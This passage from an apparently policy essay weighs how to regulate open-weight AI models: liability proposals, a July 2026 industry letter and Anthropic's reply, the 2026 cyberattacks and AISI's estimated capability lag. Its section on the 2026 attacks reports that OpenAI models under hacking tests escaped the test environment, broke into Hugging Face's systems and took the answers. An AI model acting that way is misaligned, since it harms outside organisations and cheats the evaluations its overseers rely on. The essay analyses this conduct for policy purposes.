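The test is sensible but hard to apply without the kind of regulation its author wants to keep exceptional. Officials can't have clear evidence about an unpublished model unless someone has tested it, so the most capable models would need routine testing. The second condition could also excuse almost any release if one foreign developer was willing to publish something similar, and two developers could each use the other's willingness to justify their own release.

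Buytaert's approach has a further problem when the party with control cannot be found or has no money. Holding a criminal responsible for deliberate misuse is fair, but it adds nothing to existing criminal law. The approach therefore works best along the chain of businesses between the developer and the public.

#### Dividing the model itself

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), separate AI into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. A company can open or close each component to a different degree, which they call "differential openness". It might publish its safety tests and system prompts but keep the weights private, or publish the weights and let only auditors see the training data.

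They argue that American liability law rewards the wrong choices. A developer that publishes weights "as is" can say that it no longer controls what people do with them, and a victim may struggle to trace the harm back to it. But if a developer publishes its safety tests, it gives claimants a record of what it knew. Publishing weights, the most irreversible kind of openness, may therefore carry the least legal risk. They suggest studying protection for developers that disclose safety information, liability for hosts that could have prevented foreseeable misuse, and a "duty to inquire" for businesses that use a model. Under that duty, a hospital or bank would have to read the published warnings before relying on the model.

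They don't present these as finished proposals, and they warn that broader liability could crush volunteer projects that can't afford a lawsuit. The EU has already reduced this danger by exempting free software supplied outside a business. The *Washington Examiner* article objects to making developers indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties build. That is a fair limit on any such system, but it doesn't excuse a developer for a defect present at release.

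The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that Congress protect leading AI laboratories from antitrust law only if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations of the risk. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and the laboratories want protection from it so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models.

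This is the only proposal here that combines testing before release with a duty to release. A regular schedule would help businesses that now rely on Chinese models because American releases are occasional and unpredictable, but it would put pressure on evaluators to approve each model in time. The safe harbour concerns competition law, so it would not protect a developer from a claim that its model had injured someone.

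### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter hosted on Microsoft's website. The investment firm Foundation Capital reports in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that the letter started with 25 signatories and grew to more than 200. OpenAI and Google signed the day after publication. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own statement on 27 July.

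The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It still opposes prohibition. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions". They want public investment in computing power and testing tools, and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

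Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to launch an attack. It agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". Both sides want targeted laws against improperly copying closed models using those models' answers.

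Anthropic did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It thought the opposite was at least as likely in each case, and wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to settle such questions. It also asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China. Its main fear is an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, and such a government could keep its model secret.

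The letter and Anthropic's statement are closer than the publicity suggested. The letter argues mainly against prohibition, which Anthropic did not propose, and it supports rigorous evaluation without saying it should be compulsory. They differ most over timing, since Anthropic wants tests before release and the letter favors protections based on harm that has already appeared. Anthropic's statement also doesn't address what should happen to an open-weight model that fails, which is the hardest part. *Astral Codex Ten* makes a similar complaint, noting that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

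Every participant had money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open-weight models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run the models on, and Hugging Face distributes them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free competitors push its prices down. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI has interests on both sides. It signed the letter and has published open-weight models, but according to Axios, it and Anthropic have both warned officials about the most powerful ones.

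These interests justify checking each claim but not dismissing it. Lobbying has continued since. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Evidence from the attacks of 2026

Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, without the restrictions that normally limit such work. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models inferred that Hugging Face held the answers. They escaped the test environment, broke into the company's systems and took the answers. Hugging Face had already contained the attack when OpenAI contacted it.

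Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the security incident with leading commercial models. Their requests included real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The model helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the passwords and other credentials in those records never left the company.

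The incident is awkward for supporters of release controls because keeping the weights secret did not prevent it. One of the models was still unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for it. Supporters therefore also need rules on internal testing. But the incident strengthens their claim about dangerous abilities, since the models carried out a serious attack without a person directing it. OpenAI could stop its models and tighten its procedures, which no developer could do for thousands of downloaded copies.

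The investigation is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need them. A closed model with fewer restrictions might have done the same analysis, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to one. Such a programme helps only organisations that join before an attack, and some organisations can't send sensitive records to an outside company. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable local model ready, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

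#### The autumn cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a wider problem in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. One of the hacking tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

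The agency did not say how many attackers used each kind of model, so its findings cannot show that open weights caused the rise. Restricting only the publication of weights, or only the resellers, would have left the other source available to attackers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described the same mixture in July, with underground markets already selling jailbroken and custom models.

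Better figures on misuse will be hard to get. The provider of a closed model can count the abuse it detects on its own service, but Mishcon de Reya notes that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring. Published cases therefore probably understate what criminals do with open weights.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved in the attacks were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports Stout's emphasis on defence and suggests that the marginal risk in this kind of attack comes from speed and cost. Still, David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. That contradicts any simple claim that wide access favours defence.

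Some defenders are moving quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But a fix protects only organisations that install it, and the autumn's victims were often those that had neglected basic security measures.

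### What a lag of four to seven months means

Suppose a closed model appears on 1 January with a hacking ability that no earlier model had. The law requires its provider to screen requests and check customers, but does not apply to open-weight models. If AISI's estimated lag holds, an open-weight model will have the same ability between early May and early August. After that, the law mostly restricts honest customers' use of the ability, because criminals can download the open-weight model.

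The rule would still have some use, because closed developers would have released stronger models in the meantime. At any time it would cover roughly the latest four to seven months of progress. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with access to the closed models to repair their systems before attackers get equivalent tools without safeguards.

The value of a rule limited to closed services depends on how fast defenders can work. A software company can find and fix many flaws in four months, but nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. Such a rule is therefore a reasonable temporary measure against hacking and a very weak one against biological weapons.

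Criminals who wait may also save money. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. Stricter duties on closed services alone would widen that difference if providers passed on the expense, and would give honest customers another reason to switch.

Mishcon de Reya thinks closed weights delay the long-term outcome without changing it. That may be true, but repeated delays can be worthwhile if people use the time.

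### Four cases

A hospital might run an open-weight model on its own computers so that patients' records stay in the building. There is good reason to allow this. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite a study in which Meta's Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. Controlling release would rarely affect such a model, unless the developer had filtered out so much biology to pass the release test that the model became worse at infectious diseases. Governing use works well because regulators know where the hospital is and already supervise it. Dividing duties adds useful detail, because the developer must describe the model's known faults and the hospital must read that description, limit what the model can access and decide when a doctor has to approve its advice.

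A teenager who talks to a chatbot running on a laptop is much harder to protect. Controlling release offers little, since a small model would pass any test for mass harm and Buytaert's definition of catastrophe excludes ordinary product failures. Governing use also offers little, since no company sees the conversation and the user is also the likely victim. Dividing duties at least identifies people who could help beforehand. The developer can train the model to respond carefully to talk of suicide, and whoever makes the chat software can include settings for children. A distressed 15-year-old is unlikely to retrain a model, so safeguards that wouldn't stop a criminal may still work. They fail if the teenager downloads a version that someone else has stripped of them, so hosts have a reason to label such versions clearly.

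The case for governing use is strongest when a company modifies an open-weight model and serves it to a million people. Like the operator of a closed model, the company can screen requests, keep records and correct mistakes. Testing the original weights would be of limited help, because the company may have weakened the safeguards afterwards. The company should therefore test its own version and take responsibility for its changes, while the original developer remains responsible for defects in the original model.

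A criminal group running its own model will ignore licence terms and reporting duties. Its members can be punished under rules on use if the police find them, and a cloud company might cut them off if they rent its chips. Only a control on release could keep the model from them, and only if they could not get an equally capable one from another country, a thief or a reseller. Groups planning ordinary computer break-ins can usually get such a model, and their victims would gain more from better security. Testing before publication is the only one of the three approaches that acts in time against an ability that could kill thousands of people and that no public model yet has.
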